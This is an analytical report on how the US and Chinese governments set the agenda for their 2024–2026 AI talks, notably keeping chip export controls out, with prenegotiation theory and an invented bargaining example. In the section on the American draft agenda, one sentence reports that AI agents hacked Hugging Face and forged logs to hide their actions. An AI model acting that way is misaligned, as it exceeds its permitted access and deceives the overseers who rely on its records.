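# Setting the agenda for early US-China talks on AI computing power and model release

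## What does an agenda decide before rival powers sit down?

On 20 September 2026, American officials proposed to China that the two governments open a dialogue on AI and notify each other of AI incidents that reach the level of national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them were not on the agenda, according to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026). Those controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, as Stanciuc pointed out in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

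An agenda is the agreed list of issues for a negotiation, with their wording, order and grouping. Rival governments rarely have one when they first make contact. They work it out in prenegotiation, or "talks about talks", when they decide whether to negotiate, about what and by what procedure. Berridge (2022), in *Prenegotiations*, counts prenegotiation as the first stage of negotiation despite its name, and adds that it is usually informal and out of public view, especially when only two states take part.

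Much of the thinking about this stage goes back to Harold Saunders, who served on the US National Security Council and in the State Department and took part in the Arab-Israeli diplomacy of the 1970s. In *International Negotiation* (1984) and a 1985 journal article, Saunders divided the process of reaching a settlement into four phases, which were defining the problem, committing to negotiate, arranging the negotiation, and negotiating. The written agenda mostly takes shape in the arranging phase, which he warned could last for months or years while the parties argued over diplomatic codewords and the shape of the table. But by then the definition of the problem has already narrowed the agenda. Saunders recalled that in the 1940s people understood the Palestine problem as two peoples claiming one land. After 1949 governments treated it as a quarrel between Israel and the Arab states, and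 the Palestinians were left out of the definition for some twenty years.

Saunders thought talks would fail unless the sides shared some common definition of the problem. William Ury, commenting in the same volume, objected that Egypt and Israel made peace because they defined the problem differently. Egypt cared about sovereignty and Israel about security, so each could get what it most wanted. The two views are closer than they seem, because Saunders asked only for a definition common enough that the parties would be addressing the same issues, and Egypt and Israel had that. They needed to agree on which topics to discuss, but could have different reasons for caring about them.

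Janice Gross Stein's edited volume *Getting to the Table* (1989) tested the idea on five cases, including the Middle East, arms control and a world trade round. Stein concluded that prenegotiation set the limits of the later talks in every case and specified their agenda in at least half, a passage quoted in Pantev's *Negotiating in the Balkans* (2000). Even a rough outline helped, because it established "what would be kept off the table". Zartman's *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2008) reprints a chapter from Stein's volume that treats prenegotiation as mainly a phase of elimination. The parties discard the versions of their conflict that only one side could win and keep a few that they might resolve. They also have to discard whatever their domestic supporters would not accept. But Zartman warns that an agenda that omits the major issue may produce "an agreement but not a solution".

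### Five choices

An agenda determines which issues the sides discuss, how they word each one, what order they take them in, whether they settle them one at a time or as a package, and who meets at what level.

An agenda most visibly decides which issues will be discussed, but its wording can matter as much. In the 1970s NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on cutting their ground forces in Central Europe to an equal level of 700,000 men. The West proposed reductions from the present level, so the two alliances first had to agree on how many soldiers the East already had, and the Eastern figures were far lower than the Western ones. The American diplomat Jonathan Dean, writing in *International Negotiation*, recalled that a former colleague later asked why the West had insisted on a starting figure when it wanted a common ceiling and a way to check it. If the agenda item had named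 only the ceiling, the negotiators would have avoided years of argument over starting figures, though inspectors would still have had to count the remaining troops.

The order of issues on an agenda determines what each side has to give before it learns what it will get, and their grouping determines whether it can get something in return at the same time. In a package, the sides settle several issues together, so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Linkage is the broader term for making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. In his account of his negotiation course at Harvard, the mathematician Howard Raiffa explains that packages are appealing because one side's gain is the other's loss when there is a single issue, while both can come out ahead when there are several.

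Level covers the rank of the people who meet and the ministries they come from. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, so economic officials handled AI in the same sessions as tariffs and investment. Their work prepared a decision for the two presidents, and by 26 September the governments had agreed to start the dialogue and set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Rank matters because delegations below the top level usually carry precise instructions, and delegates can make little progress on an agenda item that their instructions don't cover.

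### Six ways to treat a contested issue

The contested issue is the one where the two sides' aims conflict most, and it could stop the talks. Suppose a country is building a dam on a river it shares with a country downstream, which wants the dam stopped. The two countries also have ordinary business to settle about fishing, ferries and flood warnings. Negotiators could handle the dam in six ways.

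| Treatment | What the sides do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Take it first | They negotiate the contested issue before anything else. | The delegations open with the height of the dam and will not discuss fishing until they have settled it. |
| Put it in a package | They settle it together with other issues, trading losses against gains. | The upstream country lowers the dam, its neighbour opens the river to its ferries, and both sign on the same day. |
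| Give it a separate track | Other officials negotiate it in parallel, and the main talks do not wait for them. | Engineers meet about the dam in one city while diplomats write the fishing rules in another. |
| Defer it | They agree to take it up later, with or without a fixed date. | The fishing treaty commits both countries to open talks on the dam within two years. |
| Leave it out | They negotiate the rest and promise nothing about the contested issue. | The countries sign a fishing treaty that does not mention the dam. |
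| Record the disagreement and go on | Each side states its position in a joint text, and they proceed with the rest. | A communiqué gives one paragraph to each country's view of the dam and then lists the fishing rules. |

The rows overlap in practice. Deferring an issue without setting a date may amount to leaving it out, except that one side can complain of a broken promise. Either side can turn a separate track back into a package, as the downstream country would if it refused to sign the fishing rules until the engineers agreed on the dam. Negotiators can also combine treatments, for instance by recording a disagreement and setting a date to return to it. Greer's statement puts chip controls in the "leave it out" row, at least for the AI talks.

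### Why the list itself becomes a fight

Listing an issue can concede that it is negotiable. If an upstream country accepts "the dam" as an agenda item, it has granted its downstream neighbour a say over what it builds on its own land, before the two sides have discussed the dam's height or the water. *What is Pre-Negotiation*, a set of study notes on diplomacy, calls such an agenda "prejudicial" as opposed to "neutral", because it may indicate that one party has already given up a vital point. Leaving an issue off can be prejudicial too. If the downstream country agrees to talks on fishing alone, its neighbour may later cite that agenda as proof that the dam was never in dispute.

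Agreeing to a single word can concede the main issue in a dispute. Saunders recounted that early in 1983, the second-ranking official of the Palestine Liberation Organization said everything would change if President Reagan replaced one word in his peace plan with "self-determination". Saunders hardly considered this a bargaining point. The word would have recognised the Palestinians as a people with a political claim of their own, and the two sides were fighting over that recognition.

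Disputes over order work in much the same way. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, it wanted Britain to recognise its sovereignty before it would withdraw, and Britain wanted a withdrawal before it would negotiate. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher thought the underlying interests were far less incompatible than these positions. But each demand about order required the other government to give up its main point before talks could start. In the Northern Ireland talks of the 1990s, John Taylor of the Ulster Unionist Party insisted that the delegates address decommissioning, the handing over of paramilitary weapons, before other matters. The Quill Project's archive shows that another delegate, Mr McCartney, then tried to turn a debate formally about the agenda into one about the weapons themselves.

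The two sides can also interpret the same order of items differently. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting*, weaker parties tend to see an agenda that opens with minor items as stalling, while stronger parties feel threatened by one that opens with the issue that could change their status.

Some negotiators avoid a fight over the agenda by waiting to write it down. More than a week into Henry Kissinger's 35-day shuttle between Israel and Syria in 1974, reporters were amazed to hear that he was still discussing principles and had neither a text nor a map to show. Saunders, who was on the trip, explained that drafting too early would have let arguments about words obscure the arguments about substance. This care matters because early agendas tend to last. Fred Iklé, a former head of the US arms control agency, observed that the categories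 used in both rounds of the US-Soviet strategic arms talks, SALT I and SALT II, went back to the Johnson administration, which left office before either round began.

### The AI issues, and why chips divide the two countries most

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation this hardware performs. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Each use of the finished model then requires additional compute. The computing power used for AI has grown exponentially since 2012 and is one of the main drivers of progress, along with better algorithms and more data, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

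Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. The ones at issue here are American limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment matters because a country that cannot buy the best chips will try to make its own, which takes much longer without the machines.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its weights (the numbers set during training) are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and can change or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, people can deploy them anywhere, including in countries that build no advanced AI of their own. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

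That is one argument for pre-release testing, in which the developer or an outside body checks a model for dangerous abilities before making it available. A model-release norm is a shared expectation about such checks, or about when a developer should hold a model back. Both countries have a starting point for such a norm, but the two differ. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China already requires certain security assessments and filings before a company launches a generative AI service to the public. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside the laboratory during training. That is still only a proposal, and Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role of this kind.

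In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can pass on part of the strong model's ability at a fraction of the cost. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of doing this systematically. Beijing calls the accusation groundless and has vowed to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

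Distillation is therefore also a serious dispute, and it has grown during 2026, but chips remain the more contentious one. An incident channel can serve both governments, and perhaps a testing rule can too, but chip controls work only to the extent that they keep China short of something it wants. Chips are also physical goods that cross borders, so Washington can restrict them directly in a way it can't restrict published weights or chatbot answers. Compute also affects the other disputes. It limits how many large models Chinese firms can train and how many users they can serve, and a firm short of it has more to gain from distillation.

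*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the first government talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, said that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. By Saunders's test, the two delegations had not yet agreed on what the problem was.

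Chip controls are therefore hard to put on the agenda. By listing them, Washington would admit that a national security measure is open to bargaining, but without them Beijing would be agreeing to talks that leave out its main grievance. An American president would also struggle to sell the concession at home. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, saw almost no support among US policymakers even for formal discussions with China on governing AI.

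## What have the US-China AI talks covered, and what was kept out?

### Geneva and the two years after it

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides had named their topics in advance. According to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, the Americans planned to focus on making AI safe and trustworthy, and to explain how Washington was using voluntary commitments from companies and mandatory safety tests. China's Foreign Ministry listed the technological risks of AI and its global governance. Neither side listed chips, and American officials had said their technology protection policies were not up for negotiation.

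The two governments sent different kinds of officials. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technologies. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese team, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Americans had come to compare ways of testing and managing AI. Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States, in which chip restrictions mattered much more than test methods. That may partly explain why the Chinese delegation turned so quickly to export controls.

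Each government then published its own summary. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had sternly objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The Americans had already refused to negotiate over the restrictions, so the Chinese delegation could only put its objection on the record.

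In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, went to Beijing, and the two governments agreed to hold a second round of AI talks. The Chinese summary, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, lists this alongside drug control, climate change, the return of illegal immigrants and video calls between military commanders. It gives no date for the second round, which never took place.

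In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries. A newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. This may overstate the talks' role, because neither government had announced nuclear weapons as a topic for Geneva, and the presidents issued the statement six months later. The commitment also required little of either government, since neither was proposing to hand launch decisions to a machine, and it included no means of verification. Still, the two presidents agreed on one AI risk while the dispute over chips was unchanged.

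Biden left office two months later. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met on 13–15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). He counted this among the three most important achievements of the visit. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. His statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions the development and governance of AI but no specific topics.

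Bessent had picked a topic that required little restraint from either government. Criminals and terrorists with a strong AI model would threaten both countries, and keeping models from them mostly means asking companies to guard their own products. His other remarks that month, in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, are consistent with this. He said that the big American developers had cooperated with the government entirely voluntarily, and that he did not want to stifle innovation. But non-state actors can download any open-weight model, and many of the best of those are Chinese. If the "protocol" covered open-weight models, Beijing would give up rather more than Washington.

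Chips were discussed around the Beijing summit but apparently not much during it. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Bloomberg that chip controls had not been a major part of the talks, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). He had gone further in September, saying they were not on the agenda at all. Meanwhile, Washington was deciding on its own which chips China could buy. It had cleared ten Chinese buyers for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under a licensing scheme that capped the volume.

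The Next Web noted that the summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text, and that the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the "standard guardrails" in the American account would cover. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

In the days around the summit, Chinese scholars described the kind of agenda they would welcome. The day before the summit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested narrower subjects, including exchanges on how to evaluate models, a shared vocabulary of risk, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted any exchange to be reciprocal and wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason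 to restrict open-source models and cloud services. These were not official positions, but the subjects the governments eventually took up were close to those on Xiao's list.

### The American draft and the New York talks

The fullest account of what Washington wanted to discuss is a Reuters report from early September, which ran as The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. Reuters relied on anonymous sources who had been briefed on the planning, and they cautioned that the agenda was still in flux. A Treasury spokesperson denied that there was a meeting planned at all. According to one of the sources, the Americans had three things in mind:

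- The two governments would cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks that AI systems direct.
- American and Chinese AI laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.
- The United States would raise its accusation that Chinese firms distil American models.

The first two items were about a shared danger. That July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done, so an American official could hardly claim that only Chinese models would carry out such attacks. Washington also worried that China would soon have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Distillation, by contrast, was an American grievance against China. The draft included it but left out the chip controls, which were a Chinese grievance against the United States.

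China still had reasons to take part. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the leaders' summit later that month. In the same week, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". A blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the two countries' experts, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals.

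When Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they proposed a dialogue and a system of notifications about serious AI incidents. Greer then said that export controls were off the agenda. China's public accounts of the meeting neither repeat nor dispute this. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong listed the subjects of the round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports them as the implementation of earlier agreements, mutual tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of a trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. The spokesperson then mentioned AI in a separate sentence, but did not mention chips.

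China may have accepted the exclusion to get the talks. The sequence of events fits, but nobody on the Chinese side has said so. Beijing may instead have decided to press the matter elsewhere.

### One agreement in two texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, a next meeting, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together, which makes the few differences more interesting.

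The most visible difference is the name. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers. China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout. The difference is not substantive, because the administration uses "SI" to mean all AI. An "SI incident" therefore need not involve a system more intelligent than people.

The two texts also differ on timing. The White House said that the two countries "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese text says they agreed to establish it, with the next exchange "in November". An exchange "by November" could be almost any contact before the end of that month. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the next exchange as the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's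 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred to a next "round", which sounds more like a session of officials.

Neither passage mentions chips, so the exclusion rests on what Greer said to reporters. The two sides could later decide to discuss computing power without changing the agreed wording. China might use the word "benefits" to raise the subject, because it can argue that a country without access to chips is missing the benefits of AI.

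The incident channel was the most concrete result, but it was quite vague. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, there was still no public word on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

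On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The reporter said that China had long argued for a broad, multilateral approach that included ethical rules, that the United States preferred a narrow one about safety and warnings, and that the new arrangement looked like the American version. Guo Jiakun replied that China had always taken a constructive part in governing AI, that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that Beijing was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not contest the reporter's description. Judging by the texts, the description was fair, since the incident channel was an American proposal and neither passage mentions the UN.

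### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was the first only in that forum, because officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. The Foreign Ministry ran the Chinese side in Geneva, but He Lifeng and the trade negotiators took over the dialogue in 2026. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) stresses the same point in its subtitle.

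Reuters' sources had named Ding Xuexiang as a possible alternative to He Lifeng to lead the Chinese side. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. He Lifeng was the natural counterpart to Bessent, who leads on China for the American side. But with He Lifeng in the role, the people in charge of the AI dialogue on both sides spend most of their time on tariffs and investment.

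The forum has the clear advantage of meeting repeatedly. The New York session was the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, while the Geneva dialogue had no regular calendar and lapsed after a single meeting. A topic attached to the trade talks is included in the preparations for every summit, and there were several summits in 2026.

The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. If the two sides fail to renew it and stop meeting, the AI talks lose their forum, even if there is no dispute about AI.

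The forum also makes it harder to keep chips out of the talks, because the chip dispute has no separate track. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule restricting Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for Beijing on the trade consultations, protested against the rule on 1 December. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* quotes the ministry's spokesperson calling it an attempt to suppress China's AI development. So the institutions that are supposed to discuss AI safety without mentioning chips also write the chip rules or protest against them. He Lifeng can raise chips with Bessent in the trade part of any meeting, and can tie progress on AI safety to progress on chips without proposing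 an agenda item.

### Two lists for November

Neither government published an agenda for the November round. Each side did let its wishes be known, though with different degrees of authority.

The Chinese list comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published soon after the Washington summit. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. It then describes three directions that the account considers realistic. The American list comes from a speech in New York on 10 November, in which Bessent described what he expected of the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) report the speech.

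| Subject | Yuyuan Tantian, after the September summit | Bessent, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Settle which events a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it does not | Set up a direct channel so that either side can promptly warn the other |
| Classes of risk | Agree on categories and grades, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control | Not named |
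| Testing before release | Not named | Exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models |
| Human control | Not named | Exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command |
| Who takes part | Give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard | Not named |
| Chips and computing power | Not named | Not named |

The lists share only the first subject, and they treat it differently. Bessent spoke of being able to warn the other side, while Yuyuan Tantian wanted a duty to warn, with deadlines and some consequence for a government that stayed silent. Such a duty would be awkward for an American administration that relies on voluntary cooperation from companies, because the companies are the first to know when one of their models has misbehaved.

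The gap on the other subjects is smaller than the table suggests. A reporting duty would require the two governments to define what they must report, and Yuyuan Tantian calls a shared definition of major risk the precondition for everything else. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use until somebody decides which abilities are dangerous. The Chinese list omits human control, but Xi had spoken at the White House in September of keeping AI "always under human control". With some goodwill, negotiators could fit most of both lists into one discussion of which AI behaviour is dangerous and how to detect it.

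Experts had already prepared part of that discussion. In November 2025 more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. They worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian had spoken to a leading participant in the two countries' unofficial (Track II) talks, so the first item on the Chinese list may well have come from those talks. If so, the two sides' experts already had a common draft on it.

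The November lists also omit several items from earlier ones. Bessent no longer named non-state actors, the focus of the "protocol" in May, and he did not list distillation or self-policing by laboratories. Perhaps the Americans dropped distillation because China would have responded by bringing up chips, but they have not said why. The disputes over distillation and chips continued outside the dialogue. Two days after Bessent's speech, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in favour of the talks, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

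Exchanging best practices on testing also commits the two countries to much less than agreeing on rules would. Bessent offered a comparison of methods, after which each country would presumably go on as before. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

### Shenzhen, and a round that left no trace

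Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The next day he announced an agreement on a subject that was on neither of the November lists. He told the broadcaster CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

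On its face this goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, because it would cover conventional war, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, whereas this one is so far an American description of a conversation, consistent with what Xi says in public but more specific. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese summary spoke of preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control, and did not mention military systems. The Czech report also raises the question of what "involved" would require. A commander might approve an operation as a whole, or might have to confirm each strike, and an army that uses AI to find targets would fight very differently under the two rules. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the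 understanding would work or be monitored.

Trump's view of regulation is harder to establish. Early in September his administration urged G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid new rules, and China signed the resulting statement, the Carolina Principles. Before the Washington summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But after Shenzhen, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. These remarks are hard to reconcile, unless he meant national rules in each country and still opposed international ones. American negotiators cannot have known clearly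 how much he would let them agree to.

The United States made no concessions to China on chips. The Commerce Department had issued its new restrictions three days before the presidents met, and Bessent said after the trip that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy.

The next round of the dialogue was supposed to follow within days. The Taiwanese newspaper udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had formally confirmed it for 27 November, that preparations were under way within the trade consultation mechanism, and that the teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda and the participants. Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November when it published Abiri's article on the 24th, five days after Shenzhen.

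It is unknown whether the round took place. Searches up to early December 2026 found no report that officials met on 27 November or any other day after the Shenzhen summit, no statement of results, and no notice from either government that it had postponed or cancelled the meeting. The 27 November date comes only from the Taiwanese report.

The silence has a few possible explanations. The officials may have met without announcing it, though both governments had publicised the September talks within days. The White House may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange it had promised "by November", and so not consider a meeting overdue. Or the trade dispute may have delayed the round. On 25 November, two days before the reported date, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its major trading partners, with a rate of 20% for China, and the next day China's Commerce Ministry reserved the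 right to respond. If the dispute did cause the delay, the choice of forum had already led to a missed meeting, but so far this is a guess based on the timing.

The presidents' next opportunity to deal with it is in December, when VOA expects Xi to travel to Miami for the G20 summit.

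## What does bargaining theory say about which issue to take first?

In September 2026 the two governments started with an easy issue, agreeing on a channel for AI incidents and leaving out chip controls. Theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether to take easy issues first, take hard issues first, or settle everything together. They disagree mostly because their assumptions differ about what each side stands to lose and when an agreement takes effect.

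### Four issues and two vetoes

Suppose China and the United States could discuss the four issues below. Each number is the gain or loss a government sees in settling that issue, compared with no deal, which is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Either government can veto any deal, and neither can offer side payments, meaning money or favours outside the list.

| Issue | China | United States |
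|---|---|---|
| Easing the limits on chip sales | +8 | −5 |
| A rule that developers test models before release | −5 | +8 |
| An incident channel | +2 | +2 |
| A Chinese demand that touches on sovereignty | +4 | −12 |

If the governments vote on each issue separately, only the channel passes. Washington vetoes the easing of chip limits and Beijing vetoes the testing rule, because each would lose 5. But if they settle chips and testing together, each gains 8 and loses 5, for a net gain of 3. Adding the channel raises each government's net gain to 5.

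The gain from the channel is too small to make up for the United States' loss on chips or China's loss on testing. A deal on chips and the channel would leave the United States at −3, and a deal on testing and the channel would leave China at −3. Each side's loss on one of these two big issues can be made up only by its gain on the other.

Any package that includes the sovereignty demand would fail because it would leave the United States with a net loss. Even the best such package for Washington, with the testing rule and the channel but no easing on chips, would give it 8 + 2 − 12 = −2.

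### Why negotiators link issues

Linkage had a poor reputation in the 1970s. Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most of the well-known cases were attempts by governments to use their power or their veto in one area to get their way in another. President Nixon, for instance, got Japan to accept an unwelcome textile agreement by tying it to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Tollison and Willett drew on the economics of exchange to point out that linkage also lets countries complete deals that benefit them all and that they could not reach one issue at a time.

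Trading chips for testing is a cooperative form of linkage. China could also use linkage as a threat, by refusing the incident channel until Washington eased the chip limits. With the numbers in the table, this threat would fail because the United States would lose 5 by easing the limits and gain only 2 from the channel. Both governments would then go without the channel. If the channel were worth 6 to Washington, the threat could work. The United States would then accept both and gain 1 overall, instead of the 6 it would have gained from the channel alone. Linkage can therefore make one side worse off than separate deals would, even when both sides prefer the package to no deal.

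Two negotiators have a zone of possible agreement if they both prefer at least one deal to no deal. Sebenius (1983) argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but can also shrink or destroy it. In the example, adding the testing rule to the chip talks creates a zone, and adding the sovereignty demand destroys it.

Negotiators can save the package by dropping the sovereignty demand. If they drop chips instead, they lose the only item on the list that could compensate China for a testing rule, and only the channel remains. The United States and China are roughly in this position. With chips off the agenda, Bessent's only proposal on testing was an exchange of best practices.

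Whether chips resemble the first row or the last depends on how much Washington thinks it would lose by easing the limits. The trade of chips for testing works as long as that loss is below 8, or below 10 if the channel is part of the package. American officials who say chip controls are not up for negotiation may believe the loss is larger than anything China could offer in return, or they may be trying to get a better deal. Neither Beijing nor outside observers can easily tell which.

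Packages also have practical drawbacks. Sebenius warned of unintended complexity and unforeseen links between issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers on linkage stressed the extra transaction costs. A deal on chips and testing would need export-control officials, AI evaluators and trade negotiators to finish at the same time, so a delay in one group would hold up the others.

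### The case for breaking a dispute up

Roger Fisher gave nearly the opposite advice in "Fractionating Conflict" (1964). He argued that governments can choose how big an issue to make of a dispute, and that they should often divide a large dispute into small questions and decide each on its merits. He later turned the idea into a drafting rule that negotiators should offer the other side a "yesable proposition", which The Harvard Crimson's *Coping With Conflict* describes as a request so specific that a plain yes is enough to start the action.

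Fisher's advice works well for the incident channel. Both governments gain from it, and they would get nothing if they kept it in a package with the sovereignty demand. Negotiators often don't know in advance whether an issue has any deal both sides could accept. *All in good time* (2007) shows formally that in this case, taking issues one at a time lets the sides avoid tying a good deal to a bad one and benefit from the easier issue without waiting for the harder one.

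The advice to keep things small works badly for chips and testing, because each is a loss for one side on its own. The two sides might agree to a package that covers both, but if a negotiator separated them, the losing side would veto each one.

But negotiators can divide issues without separating the two halves of a trade. Suppose Washington eased the limits on a few older chips (+3 for China, −1 for the US) in return for a testing rule that covered only a few dangerous abilities (−1 for China, +3 for the US). Each government would gain 2, which is less than the 3 it could get from the full trade, but each would also lose less if the other cheated.

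### What goes wrong when one side is paid first

Suppose the governments take up testing first, and each agreement takes effect as soon as they reach it. China would lose 5 by accepting the testing rule, so it would accept only if it expected to get chips afterwards. But once the rule was in effect, the United States would keep its gain of 8 whatever happened next, so it would refuse a chip deal that meant losing 5. Beijing can foresee this and vetoes the testing rule at the start. If chips come first, the United States vetoes the chip deal for the same reason. In either order, both governments end up at 0, though agreeing to both measures would have given each a gain of 3.

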